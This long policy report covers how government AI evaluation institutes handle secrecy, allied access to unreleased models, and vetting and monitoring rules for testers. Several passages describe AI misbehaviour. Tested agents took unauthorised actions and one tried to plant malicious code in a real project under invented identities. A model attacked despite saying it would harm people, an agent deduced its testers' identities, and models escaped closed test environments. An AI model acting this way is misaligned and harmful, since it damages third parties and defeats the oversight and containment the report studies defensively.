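Secrecy can also unintentionally tighten nationality restrictions. If an American institute keeps a study private, the work may lose export law's exclusion for fundamental research, and classifying it would bar nearly all foreign colleagues.

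### When a report would help an attacker

The officials who reportedly ordered the pause had a reasonable concern. A report that reproduced a working jailbreak, or a model's best answers about a pathogen, would immediately be useful to criminals. Published test questions would lose their value, and a developer who knew the threshold for a covered model could tune a model to score just below it. These risks justify keeping parts of a report private, but not withholding every report, because most of what outsiders need is in other parts.

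An institute could publish overall scores and comparisons with other models soon after a release, since customers can measure much of this themselves within days. It could describe a jailbreak in general terms once the developer has fixed the weakness, provided the jailbreak does not work on other companies' models. The hazardous questions and answers should stay private permanently, as should anything that would reveal an intelligence source. Evaluation methods can nearly always be public, and CAISSI's draft on uplift suggests that the centre still thinks so.

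The hardest scores to decide whether to publish are those from model versions with reduced safeguards. If an institute reports that a model can break into a well-defended network when it stops refusing, attackers learn which model is worth jailbreaking, the network's operators learn that they need to fix it quickly, and other governments learn that the developer's safeguards matter greatly. An institute could reasonably tell the operators and allied governments first and publish after a fixed delay. The reported instruction to pause had no public end date. One obvious time to end the pause was when the classified framework was ready. Officials finished that framework in August, but by early December NIST still had not listed a review of an American model.

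## How restrictions affect cooperation between governments

CAISI's silence about American models matters most to foreign governments. American companies make nearly all the leading closed models, and they can decide, alone or at the US government's request, whether testers in London or Brussels get access to a model before its release. Without early access, a government depends largely on what the developer and CAISI choose to share.

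Governments also check one another's results. An evaluation involves many small choices, such as which tools the model may use and how hard the testers push for its best performance, so agreement between two separate teams is better evidence than either team's result alone. But these comparisons need many attempts. In April 2026 UK AISI tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos on a 32-step simulated network attack, and the model finished it in three attempts out of ten, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. If another institute ran the same test and counted six successes in ten, the difference could be due to chance, because even two teams working in the same way would get counts that differ by three or more about one time in four. With 100 attempts each, chance would almost never produce 30 successes for one team and 60 for the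 other, so officials could be fairly sure that the teams had done something differently.

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models together. Late that year their institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their findings. In 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese company's model that was already on the market, so neither institute needed an American company's permission. Publicly visible cooperation has moved away from unreleased American models, where the two governments have most to learn from each other.

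### The international network

In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

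The United States and Britain, the network's two largest partners, describe it differently. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI founded the network and takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". British ministers talk about building public trust. The members have still reached technical agreement. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers choosing benchmarks, getting a model's best performance and keeping usable logs. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) notes that it builds on a NIST publication.

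The network has published three joint tests. The third, from July 2025, tested AI agents, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members divided the work. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Its 158 tasks came mostly from public datasets, and members translated them from English into eight languages. The agents used simulated tools, so unsafe actions, such as sending someone's bank details to a stranger, did no harm. Two other models judged each attempt, and human annotators then checked the judgements. UK AISI led the cyber strand. The aim was to find out how to test agents, and the report does not name the models.

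Nationality rules hardly affect this kind of work because it involves so few secrets. The United States did not take part in the third test, but its citizenship rule cannot be the reason, since American staff could have joined as easily as Japanese or Canadian staff did. The commerce secretary had remade the American institute a month before the results appeared, and its priorities may have changed.

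Members of the network do not all have an equal say. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) uses published documents to classify each institute's role in the three tests. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya moved from annotating data to writing tasks, and contributed ten of the 158 tasks in Singapore's strand, but the documents do not show it running a model. The EU AI Office, by contrast, ran cyber tests that others had designed.

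Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams that designed a test without controlling the computing, data, funding and model access behind it were at most partly independent. The sample is small, but the distinction between designing a test and controlling its resources is useful for richer countries too. UK AISI writes its own tests and has more computing than most universities, but it does not control access to the American models it most wants to test.

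### What allies lost in June

The export directive of 12 June 2026, which barred all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, interrupted British testing that had begun to produce results. SC Media reported that UK AISI had taken only a few hours to find a way past Fable's safeguards for single questions about software flaws. After about two days, the institute could get the model to carry out several harmful steps, though not a complete long attack. It called these interim results from a short testing period.

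Britain reportedly lobbied Washington for an exemption, although the British government denied having sought one. UK AISI recruits technical staff of almost any nationality. Xander Davies, an American interviewed in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), leads its red team, which attacks models' safeguards. An exemption for British citizens would have covered only some of the institute's staff, while one for the whole institute would have meant Washington relying on British vetting of people it had just barred.

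The European Union had even less time with the models. Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the directive ended the offer days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September.

The EU's AI Office can legally require access to general-purpose models and evaluate them, a power Britain lacks, as the defence think tank RUSI explains in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. But that power probably does not cover models that companies have not offered in Europe, and RUSI says developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. Britain relied on a good working relationship instead and got more access than the EU, until Washington intervened. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says UK AISI was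 the only body outside the United States with early access to the Mythos models.

### The trusted-partner proposal

G7 leaders met at Evian in France soon after the directive, and some tried to negotiate a "trusted partners" scheme that would give chosen countries access to the most advanced models. RUSI reports that the European leaders who met President Trump and AI company executives there did not discuss the directive itself, and that the meeting was inconclusive. The list that Commerce approved on 26 June contained only American organisations.

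With a list of trusted countries, allies would know in advance whether they qualified, but the list would not settle whether an Indian citizen at UK AISI counts as a trusted partner. It would also exclude most of the world. Chatham House warns that such a scheme would increase fears of a gap in capability and cyber security between listed countries and the rest. Kenya, for example, belongs to the evaluation network but not the G7, so it could help write the tests while only its partners had access to the models.

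Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski propose that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other, according to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026). This makes sense because a contract with Anthropic would not have helped anyone in June, when the company had to obey its own government. A guarantee between governments would bind the one that can cut off access. It might still fail in a crisis, but a government would find it harder to break a written promise to an ally than to send a letter to a company.

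Woodward and Rogoyski also offer Washington a reason to agree. Europe paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, partly because the United States might one day deny it the GPS signal, and they expect unexplained limits on AI to prompt the same duplication. The comparison probably overstates how easily allies could stop relying on American AI. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves think Britain cannot compete directly with American developers, and they recommend running AI models locally instead. The strongest models a government can run that way are often Chinese, and Washington is unlikely to want its allies to rely on them.

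### The Mythos 5.1 case

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The Financial Times reported soon afterwards that the company had not let UK AISI test the model before release, though comparable American organisations had access. According to the newspaper, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch.

The first evidence came from unnamed people. The Cabinet Office did not deny the report. Its spokesperson told ITPro (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*) that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release a week earlier.

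Later in the month, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. The request also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had released two days before Politico's report, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

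Anthropic has not fully explained its decision, and it declined to comment to Politico. It announced that only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the US government to include more partners at home and abroad. It is not publicly known whether the White House had made its request by 1 September.

Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that UK AISI could test Mythos 5 even though that model had also been limited to American organisations. One possible explanation for the change is an incident in July, in which the institute had given models internet access and switched off their cyber safeguards for a test. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one run, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities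 to persuade its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its controls, which may have affected the British tests of the next model.

British testers at the institute could presumably still use Fable 5.1, which was open to the public from the same day. According to Anthropic, it is the same model as Mythos 5.1 but with stricter safeguards on subjects such as biology and cyber security. The testers lost the chance to see what the model could do when it did not refuse, and to report weaknesses while the company could still fix them before launch.

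The Trump administration reversed its request in October. The reversal covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and followed behind-the-scenes lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). American developers can now give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters report that cites the Telegraph.

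On 23 October UK AISI published a further study of the July incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The institute was therefore still publishing awkward findings about an American company's model after access returned.

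| Model and release date in 2026 | Did UK AISI test it before release? | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos preview, April | Yes | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June | Yes, but the Commerce Department's directive cut off testing on 12 June | Anthropic, then the Commerce Department |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | No | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra, early September | Yes | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, 22 September | Reportedly not | The companies, at the White House's request |

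### Why Britain lost access

British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist to align with the Trump administration. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, called the Mythos 5.1 report "just the start of what is to come". In his view, Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and a British-led group of institutes that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He thinks a British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years is not serious.

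The June directive fits the view that nationality rules are excluding allies' testers, because it put British and Chinese evaluators in the same position. The September request instead concerned an institution, regardless of its staff's nationality. Presumably a Canadian engineer at an approved American bank could use Mythos 5.1, while Davies, an American, could not use it in London. No American official quoted in the September reports complained about the nationality of UK AISI's staff, so requiring them to be British citizens would probably not have preserved the institute's access to the models.

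The reversal came less than three weeks after Politico's report, which is some evidence against McBride's forecast. But the White House stopped the access without a new law and could do so again. The two governments still disagree about regulation, since Britain wants common international standards and President Trump prefers companies to police themselves.

A government can also have good reasons to get access to a model before its partners do. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, even a few weeks' head start lets American agencies fix their own networks before anyone else learns what to look for. The July incident also gave developers a reason to ask how outside testers contain a model. But the problem was not limited to foreign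 testers. Anthropic's own review covered four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests.

The case for secrecy was weak for Mythos 5.1 in particular, because anyone could use its public counterpart from the first day. Reviewing models one country at a time can also exclude foreign testers without a ban. If an American review takes the full 30 days that the June executive order allows and the company launches immediately afterwards, British testers have no time before release. UK AISI needed only about two days to make substantial progress against Fable's safeguards, so even a week of simultaneous testing by the two governments would preserve much of the benefit. It would also make use of the larger team. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that UK AISI has more capacity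 overall than its American counterpart.

Company choices explain the events of early September better than government rules do. OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6 Astra at about the time Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, though both companies answered to the same administration. The official told Politico that an American review first had been "our policy with every new frontier model", but this would explain the difference only if American testers had already finished with Astra. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. A British law might work for models sold in Britain, but it would have the same difficulty as the EU's law with models that companies keep in their home countries.

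By late September the companies had less freedom to choose. Both had received the same request, and access returned when the White House dropped it. RUSI argues that a company negotiating alone is easy to pressure, especially one that the Pentagon has already labelled a supply-chain risk, as it had Anthropic. Giving the US government early access can also bring a company contracts. That might explain why Anthropic held back a model when OpenAI did not, but this is a guess, as neither company has discussed its motives. RUSI thinks a shared standard for access would give developers a stronger basis for refusing.

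### Whether foreign governments believe an all-citizen team

Nobody seems to have asked foreign officials whether CAISI's citizenship rule makes them trust its findings less, but their actions suggest that the rule matters little. UK AISI put its name on the Kimi K3 assessment alongside CAISI's, and the network's members based their first guidance partly on NIST's work. CAISI's estimate of how far GLM-5.2 lagged in cyber skills also matched a separate British estimate.

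These cases are an easy test, however, because other countries could examine the models themselves. Trust matters more when nobody outside can repeat the work. In June, allied governments lost access to two models over a security finding they could not check. Knowing who had run the tests would not have helped them, because their doubts would have been about the U.S. government's motives. NIST's statement that CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network gives foreign readers a better reason for caution than the nationality of CAISI's scientists does.

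UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the network's members agreed evaluators should explain their methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the work. The network's account of what makes results credible does not mention nationality. Members did not agree on what evaluators should keep private. Canada's institute has since argued that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold dangerous test questions and details of jailbreaks.

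Published work seems to have done more for UK AISI's reputation than its staffing has. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute after it had evaluated Mythos, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She had a strong reason to promote the institute, but the interest she described followed a public finding.

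Foreign staff could be most useful when results must stay secret. An allied evaluator who had spent six months at CAISSI could tell their own government whether the team had run its tests fairly, even if that government never saw the questions. The talent exchanges in the House bill would allow this. But the visitor would have to see much of the secret work to be credible, so an exchange limited to public benchmarks would do little to build trust in results that other governments cannot check.

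## How to write an access rule: nationality bars, vetting by role and technical controls

Before a visitor from an allied institute can judge CAISSI's secret work, someone must decide what the visitor may see, and permanent staff need the same decision. It is better to start an access rule with the material being protected than with nationality. Governments tend to start with nationality because it is easy to check, but one rule then covers both an engineer who writes public software and a chemist who holds the answers to a weapons test. After the material, the rule should cover clearances, eligibility, copying, monitoring and review, roughly in that order, because each choice leaves less to decide in the next. For example, a post that involves no secrets needs no clearance, and if nobody can copy a file, it matters less who works near it.

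### Sorting the work

In 1982 a National Academies panel under the physicist Dale Corson examined how the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology. It found that a great deal was leaking, but that open university research accounted for very little of it. The panel advised the government to guard a few small areas strictly and leave the rest alone. It would restrict unclassified research only under four conditions:

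- the field was moving quickly from basic science to use;
- the technology had direct military applications, or consisted of production know-how with both civilian and military uses;
- the Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit from it soon;
- the United States was the only source, or the other sources guarded it equally well.

Even then, the strictest measures the panel wanted were keeping visitors from named countries off the project and giving the funding agency 60 days to comment on a manuscript.

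These conditions can also be applied to an evaluator's material if "military" is replaced with "harmful". A jailbreak that the developer has not yet fixed meets all four. UK AISI's public testing software fails the fourth, since anyone can download it. Knowledge of what an unreleased model can do meets that condition for only a few months, until open-weight models catch up. A list of sensitive items therefore needs to include dates.

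The usual objection to guarding a small area strictly is that its boundaries must be clear. Nuclear weapons design has fairly clear boundaries, but a general-purpose model uses the same weights to answer questions about viruses and everyday subjects. JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the US government, met a similar difficulty when the National Science Foundation (NSF) asked it about research security. In 2019 it found that foreign influence was a real problem of uncertain size, and advised treating hidden foreign commitments as breaches of research integrity. In 2024 it advised against controls on whole fields, which are broad and change quickly, and preferred to assess the risks of particular projects. NSF's proposed ban on work with listed organisations takes the opposite approach. An evaluation body can follow JASON by classifying specific items and tasks, such as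 the answer key to a pathogen test, because a whole field such as biology is too large to guard.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives a more detailed breakdown of access, based on work with 39 experts for the defence think tank RUSI. It distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, a tester can only ask the model questions and read its replies. Grey-box access adds some internal data or the ability to retrain the model on the tester's own examples. White-box access includes the weights. The paper also rates how much each kind of access helps an attacker. Reading a model's internals carries a high risk of theft, and being able to alter them is the most dangerous kind of access. Asking questions is among the safest overall, but it still carries a high risk of jailbreaks. It also carries a medium risk of theft, because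 an attacker can train a copy on the replies. Test results carry a high risk of accidental exposure.

Google supported the project, and the ratings are expert judgements about partly hypothetical threats. Hurel and colleagues also wrote for private evaluators and left out government regulators, so their matrix has no row for classified intelligence. A public institute would have to add one, but it could use most of the other rows unchanged.

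Sorting usually fails because managers put more and more posts in the top level, since nobody gets into trouble for doing so. An outsider can spot this when the share of top-level posts grows every year, or when a manager cannot name the item that puts a post there. Sorting can also be too loose or out of date, and staff then keep asking for one-off access to material above their level.

### Deciding who needs a clearance

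Only classified material strictly requires a clearance. An institute could still clear everyone, which would let it move people freely between projects and might reassure nervous companies. But American clearances ordinarily go only to citizens, and the highest British clearance normally requires ten years' residence, so clearing everyone would bring back the broad bar that sorting was meant to avoid.

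An evaluation body can often split the job so that uncleared testers measure what the model can do, and one or two cleared colleagues compare the results with what intelligence agencies know about real attackers. The testers may then never learn which result mattered, and may design the next test badly. Their cleared colleagues can reduce this problem by asking for particular tests without explaining why.

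Access rules are harder to write for emergencies. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) concludes that existing American hiring and clearance routes cannot bring in outside specialists as quickly as a national security crisis would demand. Most of the expertise is in companies, universities and nonprofits. One promising route is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets an agency borrow staff from institutions such as universities and share the cost, though it too has significant limits. An institute could also clear a reserve of outside experts in advance. It would have to keep renewing clearances that some of them never use, but that seems worthwhile if a crisis is at all likely.

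Any vetting scheme also needs enough vetters. C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026) reports that academics and former intelligence officials fear automated tools will misread the timing and nature of research partnerships, and so hide real espionage among false alarms. David Cattler, who ran the American clearance agency until September 2025, thinks such tools are very useful for finding patterns in large datasets but wants human analysts to judge "context and intent". Three easily measured signs of an overloaded system are how long people wait, how many give up while waiting, and how many cleared staff have not opened a classified file in a year.

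### Choosing who is eligible

New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026) reports that eleven senators urged the energy secretary in January to bar Chinese citizens from the national laboratories. They argued that vetting cannot be enough because Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services and Beijing pressures people abroad. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Senate Hearing 119-45* covered the same concern about staff from "countries of risk" at the 17 laboratories.

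Beijing can put the same pressure on a naturalised American with parents in Shanghai, whom the senators' ban would not exclude. Repeated checks on anyone with relatives exposed to such pressure would therefore address the risk at least as well as a nationality bar.

The most developed alternative is *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published by Just Security in July 2026 and co-written by Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer now at the Law Reform Institute. It proposes vetting foreign staff at American AI companies in proportion to the harm each person could do. For most employees, the company would check only immigration status and government lists. People who query unreleased models, or run chemical, biological or cyber tests, would also be reviewed for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties and continuing contact with government agents.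 The few who could move model weights or switch off safeguards would face something close to a clearance investigation, with a long questionnaire and continuous checks.

The contacts test comes from section 126.18 of the American weapons-export rules, which lets some organisations share technical data with foreign employees who pass it. Companies have therefore used a version of it for years, which is a considerable advantage over a scheme invented for AI. But the test also counts continuing contact with a country's ordinary nationals, and almost every Chinese researcher keeps in touch with family in China. Unless reviewers distinguish contact with relatives from contact with officials, the test will have the same effect as a nationality bar and take longer to apply.

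Just Security also accepts one exclusion. The State Department's policy is to deny Chinese nationals licences for weapons data, and a company can't always predict whether a model's answer will contain such data. Companies would therefore probably have to keep Chinese nationals off work designed to draw weapons-related answers out of a model. This nationality bar would cover only one small area, much like the one the Corson panel was willing to allow.

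Exclusion can also create the danger it is meant to prevent. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a researcher who loses a grant because of an affiliation still has the idea, and knows the objection was about security, not merit. In rare cases, an unscrupulous researcher might offer the idea to a foreign military. The risk is small with job applicants who have never seen anything secret, but much greater with staff who lose their posts when a rule changes, because they leave with whatever they remember.

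The White House's August 2026 science strategy gives drafters little help in choosing an access rule. According to Graham's report, the strategy aims both to attract foreign talent in national security fields and to find new ways to protect research. Those aims are hard to reconcile with a general bar on foreigners, but officials could cite them to support either individual vetting or a list of trusted countries.

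| Who is eligible | What speaks for it | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens only | Quick to check; matches clearance rules | Admits disloyal citizens; loses rare specialists | Incidents among citizens; long vacancies in small fields |
| Citizens of the country and named allies | Wider pool; allied governments can supply records | Still excludes most Chinese researchers; the list follows diplomacy | Managers keep requesting exceptions for the same few nationalities |
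| Anyone except citizens of a few hostile states | Targets the highest estimated risk | Treats a dissident and an agent alike | The rule rejects people in whom vetting would find no worrying tie |
| Anyone who passes vetting for the post | Examines the person, citizens included | Becomes a formality, or a disguised nationality bar | Reviewers reject almost nobody, or mostly people of one origin |

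### What discrimination law allows

An American employer that limits jobs to citizens as a precaution can break the law. The Immigration and Nationality Act protects permanent residents (with some exceptions), refugees and people with asylum from losing a job because they are not citizens. An employer may insist on citizenship only if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Export rules do not require it, because they treat these groups like citizens.

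The Justice Department has penalised firms that misunderstood this. The law firm Clifford Chance paid $132,000 in 2018 after it kept noncitizens off a project with controlled data. Honda Aircraft paid about $45,000 in 2019 over job adverts restricted by citizenship, and General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 over demands that permanent residents show foreign passports for its export checks. The department sued SpaceX in 2023, accusing it of turning away refugees and people granted asylum, but dropped the case in 2025.

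CAISSI's citizenship rule is legally safe because the 1976 executive order requires it. A contractor such as Scale AI lacks that protection unless its contract provides it, so an agency that wants only citizens on a contractor's team has to write that into the contract. An agency that doesn't want this should say so, or cautious lawyers may impose it anyway. A sensible contractor would hire first and then ask every recruit the same export-control questions, separately from the right-to-work check. People on temporary visas have less protection against a citizenship requirement, but the Civil Rights Act still forbids discrimination by national origin. An employer could therefore be liable for rejecting a Canadian citizen because she was born in Iran.

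State law can also obstruct vetting. Many AI companies have their headquarters in California, where an employer that buys an investigative report on an applicant must disclose the inquiry and let the applicant request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence at all, because no one wants to give a counterintelligence assessment to the person it describes. Just Security suggests that the government could hold the sensitive information and give companies only a recommendation, building on a June 2026 presidential memorandum that mentions help with vetting. Applicants would then find it harder to correct mistakes, which is a serious drawback when the records are foreign and possibly wrong.

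In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 counts nationality as part of race, so a private company cannot normally reject a qualified Indian applicant for being Indian. The Act makes exceptions for rules that limit Crown employment by nationality or residence, and for proportionate action to safeguard national security. UK AISI's parent department can rely on the first exception. A private firm writing tests for the institute would probably need the second, and a tribunal could ask why limits on copying would not have been enough. A residence requirement is easier to defend because it applies to everyone, but a private employer still has to justify it, since it affects foreigners more. A department that has sorted its posts by what they involve will already have written reasons for its restrictions.

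### Limiting what people can copy

Approving people is not enough to keep a model secure. In 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues cite this as a case of accidental exposure. Asking about the researchers' nationality would not have prevented it.

The controls they suggest include sealed computing environments from which nobody can export a file, connections that allow only what the task requires, and logins that expire automatically. They make the developer responsible for all the technical controls on their list, and the developer and evaluator jointly responsible for most of the procedures, including security screening of personnel. An institute therefore has to negotiate with the developer for parts of the system, and a company that wants to limit what a tester sees may present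 a restriction as a security measure.

Some tests can run without either side revealing its secrets. *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* (Collins, 2026) describes a March 2026 research agreement between CAISI (now CAISSI) and the nonprofit OpenMined. OpenMined's PySyft software lets researchers analyse data without seeing or copying it. In the simplest arrangement, an evaluator writes the test code using made-up sample data and sends it to the organisation that holds the real data. That organisation inspects the code, runs it and returns only the result. If both sides have secrets, they can use a sealed machine that neither controls. An institute could then learn that a company's model answered 312 of 500 test questions correctly without holding the model or showing the company the questions.

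With such a system, a foreign virologist could help score a test on a model she had no permission to use. The method works well for fixed sets of questions but poorly for jailbreaking, because the tester has to read each reply before deciding what to try next. The results can also reveal the answer key if a user can score single questions without limit, so the system should return only totals and limit the number of runs.

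Limits on copying fail when they are so awkward that staff photograph screens or ask for exceptions every week. They also fail, less visibly, when each approval takes days, so the team gives up open-ended work and then reports that a model is safe when testers with better access would have found a danger. An institute can check for this by giving two people full access to one model and comparing what they find with the team's normal result.

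### Monitoring access

In July 2026, agents that UK AISI was testing attacked real targets, which showed that an evaluator has to monitor the models as well as the staff. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains what the institute changed before it resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it tightened control of internet access, began to monitor tests while they ran, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments.

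Models can also learn things about their testers. According to UK AISI's summary, in April an open-source agent called OpenClaw ran inside one of the institute's isolated test environments. Despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent like this with a route to the internet can leak confidential information even if no employee is disloyal. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) therefore advises testers to use short-lived credentials, to practise emergency shutdowns, and not to depend on prompts or on the model's own safeguards.

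Ordinary staff monitoring records which files each person opens, but a model can produce dangerous information that was never in a file. Just Security recommends logging what people ask a model and what it replies. The log will contain any dangerous answers, so whoever reviews it needs vetting at the highest level used in the tests.

Google's records held the evidence against Linwei Ding for months before anyone looked at them. Monitoring most often fails because nobody reads the logs. An institute can test for this by having a colleague move a harmless marked file to a forbidden place every few months and timing how long it takes anyone to notice. A system that raises 200 false alarms a week will do badly on this test. Closely watching only foreign staff would miss every citizen in the earlier table of thefts, except by luck, and would give foreign colleagues a good reason to leave.

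### Reviewing the rule

Access should expire unless someone renews it. Hurel and colleagues treat old accounts that still work as a risk at every level of access, and recommend fixed end dates and a checklist for people who leave. The rule should also expire, for instance after two years, so that someone has to justify keeping it with the records kept under it.

The institute should review the rule early if a developer fixes a jailbreak or releases a model, or if an open-weight model matches one that the institute has been guarding. In October 2026 UK AISI published a test of whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information, and considered what this meant for controls on access to such tools. If anyone with a good agent can rebuild a tool in an afternoon, the institute gains little by restricting it. A new theft or a change in export law would be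 a reason to consider tightening the rule.

NIST's attempt to limit foreign researchers' stays showed why a new rule should be in writing and apply only to new agreements. The rule should also state who can grant exceptions and how to appeal. If officials grant nearly all requests for exceptions, the rule is too strict. If nobody requests one, applicants may have stopped believing that exceptions exist.

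### Three rules for a staff of 100

The calculation again uses a hypothetical body with 100 technical staff, 30 of them foreign nationals. It assumes that 50 people build public software or test open-weight models (level 1), 40 question unreleased models through an interface (level 2), and ten hold hazardous answer keys, unfixed jailbreaks or classified reports (level 3). H is the average damage from a theft at level 2, in pounds.

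| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign nationals at levels 1, 2 and 3 | 15, 12 and 3 | The same share at each level |
| A citizen's chance of stealing in a year | 1 in 1,000 | The high figure used earlier; the low one was 1 in 100,000 |
| A foreign national's chance | 6 times a citizen's | The Cato Institute's ratio for the foreign-born |
| Damage from a theft | None at level 1, H at level 2, 10H at level 3 | Guess |
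| Price of a lost year of skilled work | £200,000 | Guess |
| Citizens hired in place of foreign nationals | Do 5% less work | Guess |
| Posts with three suitable candidates | Five a year (two at level 1, two at level 2, one at level 3); under a citizen-only rule, 14% stay empty for a year | The earlier applicant example |
| Effect of vetting | Prevents a quarter of thefts at level 2 and half at level 3 | Guess |
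| Cost of vetting | 1.9 years of work a year, for an administrator and for recruits who do less useful work while they wait | Guess |
| Effect of strict technical limits | Prevent 60% of thefts at level 2 and 30% at level 3, where people carry more secrets in their heads | Guess |
| Cost of technical limits | Three years of work a year, for two engineers and a 2% delay to 50 staff | Guess |

The price of a lost year may be too low. UK AISI pays less than private companies, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, and failing to run a test could cost far more than the salary saved. But doubling the price would double every result below, so the rules would keep the same order.

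A citizen-only rule prevents n × (p_f − p_c) thefts a year at each level. That is 12 × (0.006 − 0.001) = 0.06 at level 2 and 3 × 0.005 = 0.015 at level 3. Thefts at level 1 do no harm. If a theft at level 2 does H of damage, a theft at level 3 does 10H, so the rule prevents 0.06H + 0.15H = 0.21H of damage a year. It also loses 1.5 years of work through weaker replacements (5 per cent of 30 people) and 0.7 through empty posts, a total of 2.2 years, or £440,000. The rule breaks even when 0.21H equals £440,000, which means a theft does about £2.1 million of damage at level 2 and £21 million at level 3.

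Vetting and technical limits apply to citizens as well, so their benefit is a share of all expected thefts. Without any rule, the institute expects 0.1 thefts a year at level 2 and 0.025 at level 3. Vetting by role prevents 0.025 thefts a year at level 2 and 0.0125 at level 3, a benefit of 0.15H. Open hiring with strict technical limits prevents 0.06 at level 2 and 0.0075 at level 3, a benefit of 0.135H.

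The last column repeats the calculation but assumes that foreign nationals are only twice as likely as citizens to steal, which might suit a team recruited mostly from allied countries.

| Rule | Yearly cost | H at which it breaks even, if foreign nationals are 6 times as likely to steal | If they are twice as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens only, all posts | £440,000 | £2.1 million | £10.5 million |
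| Vetting by role | £380,000 | £2.5 million | £4.9 million |
| Open hiring, strict technical limits | £600,000 | £4.4 million | £8.5 million |
| Citizens only at level 3, no new rule elsewhere | £58,000 | £0.4 million | £1.9 million |

A lower break-even figure means that the rule is worthwhile for less serious thefts. With a ratio of 6, the full citizen-only rule has a slightly lower break-even figure than vetting by role. With a ratio of 2, it is worthwhile only if thefts are more than twice as damaging as vetting by role requires. The two figures are equal at a ratio a little above four. An official's view of the rule should therefore depend heavily on which foreigners would apply, and the published ratios are too crude to settle that.

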